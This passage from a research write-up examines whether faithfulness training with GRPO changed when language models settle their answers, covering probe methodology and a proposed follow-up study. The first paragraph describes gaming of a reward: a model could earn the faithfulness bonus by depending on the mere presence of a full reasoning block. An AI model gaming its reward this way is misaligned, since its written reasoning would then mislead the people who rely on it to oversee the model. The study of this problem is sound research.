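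The bonus may have rewarded the wrong thing. It went to any decision that changed when the reasoning was cut short, but much of that sensitivity came from disturbing the usual format. A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a complete block of reasoning, whatever the block contained. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward, which described about 15 in every 16 groups in the original setup. More varied sampling in a separate run cut this to about 3 in 16, but decision quality did not reach a higher level.

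The original model showed almost no sign of settling its answer early, so the training also had little to remove. Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal when they used full conversations instead of the reconstructed three-line versions that produced most of their probe results. The comparison between trained models seems to have used the short versions, so it may have missed a change in that signal.

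Unchanged probe readings wouldn't establish whether training changed when the model settles its answer. Dalton found that probes for carried digits were about equally accurate at matching positions in a model after supervised fine-tuning and after its full post-training. Yet the answer the model gave when asked directly changed substantially during the reasoning, and usually became stably correct only near the end. Dalton therefore recommends checking probes against direct answers and causal interventions.

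No published study seems to have probed a model for an early answer both before and after faithfulness training that demonstrably worked. Hong and colleagues' multiplication models would be a good place to start, because the training appeared to change how they used their written work. Researchers could fit separate probes to each model before and after training, and test how well the probes predict the digits of the product from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.
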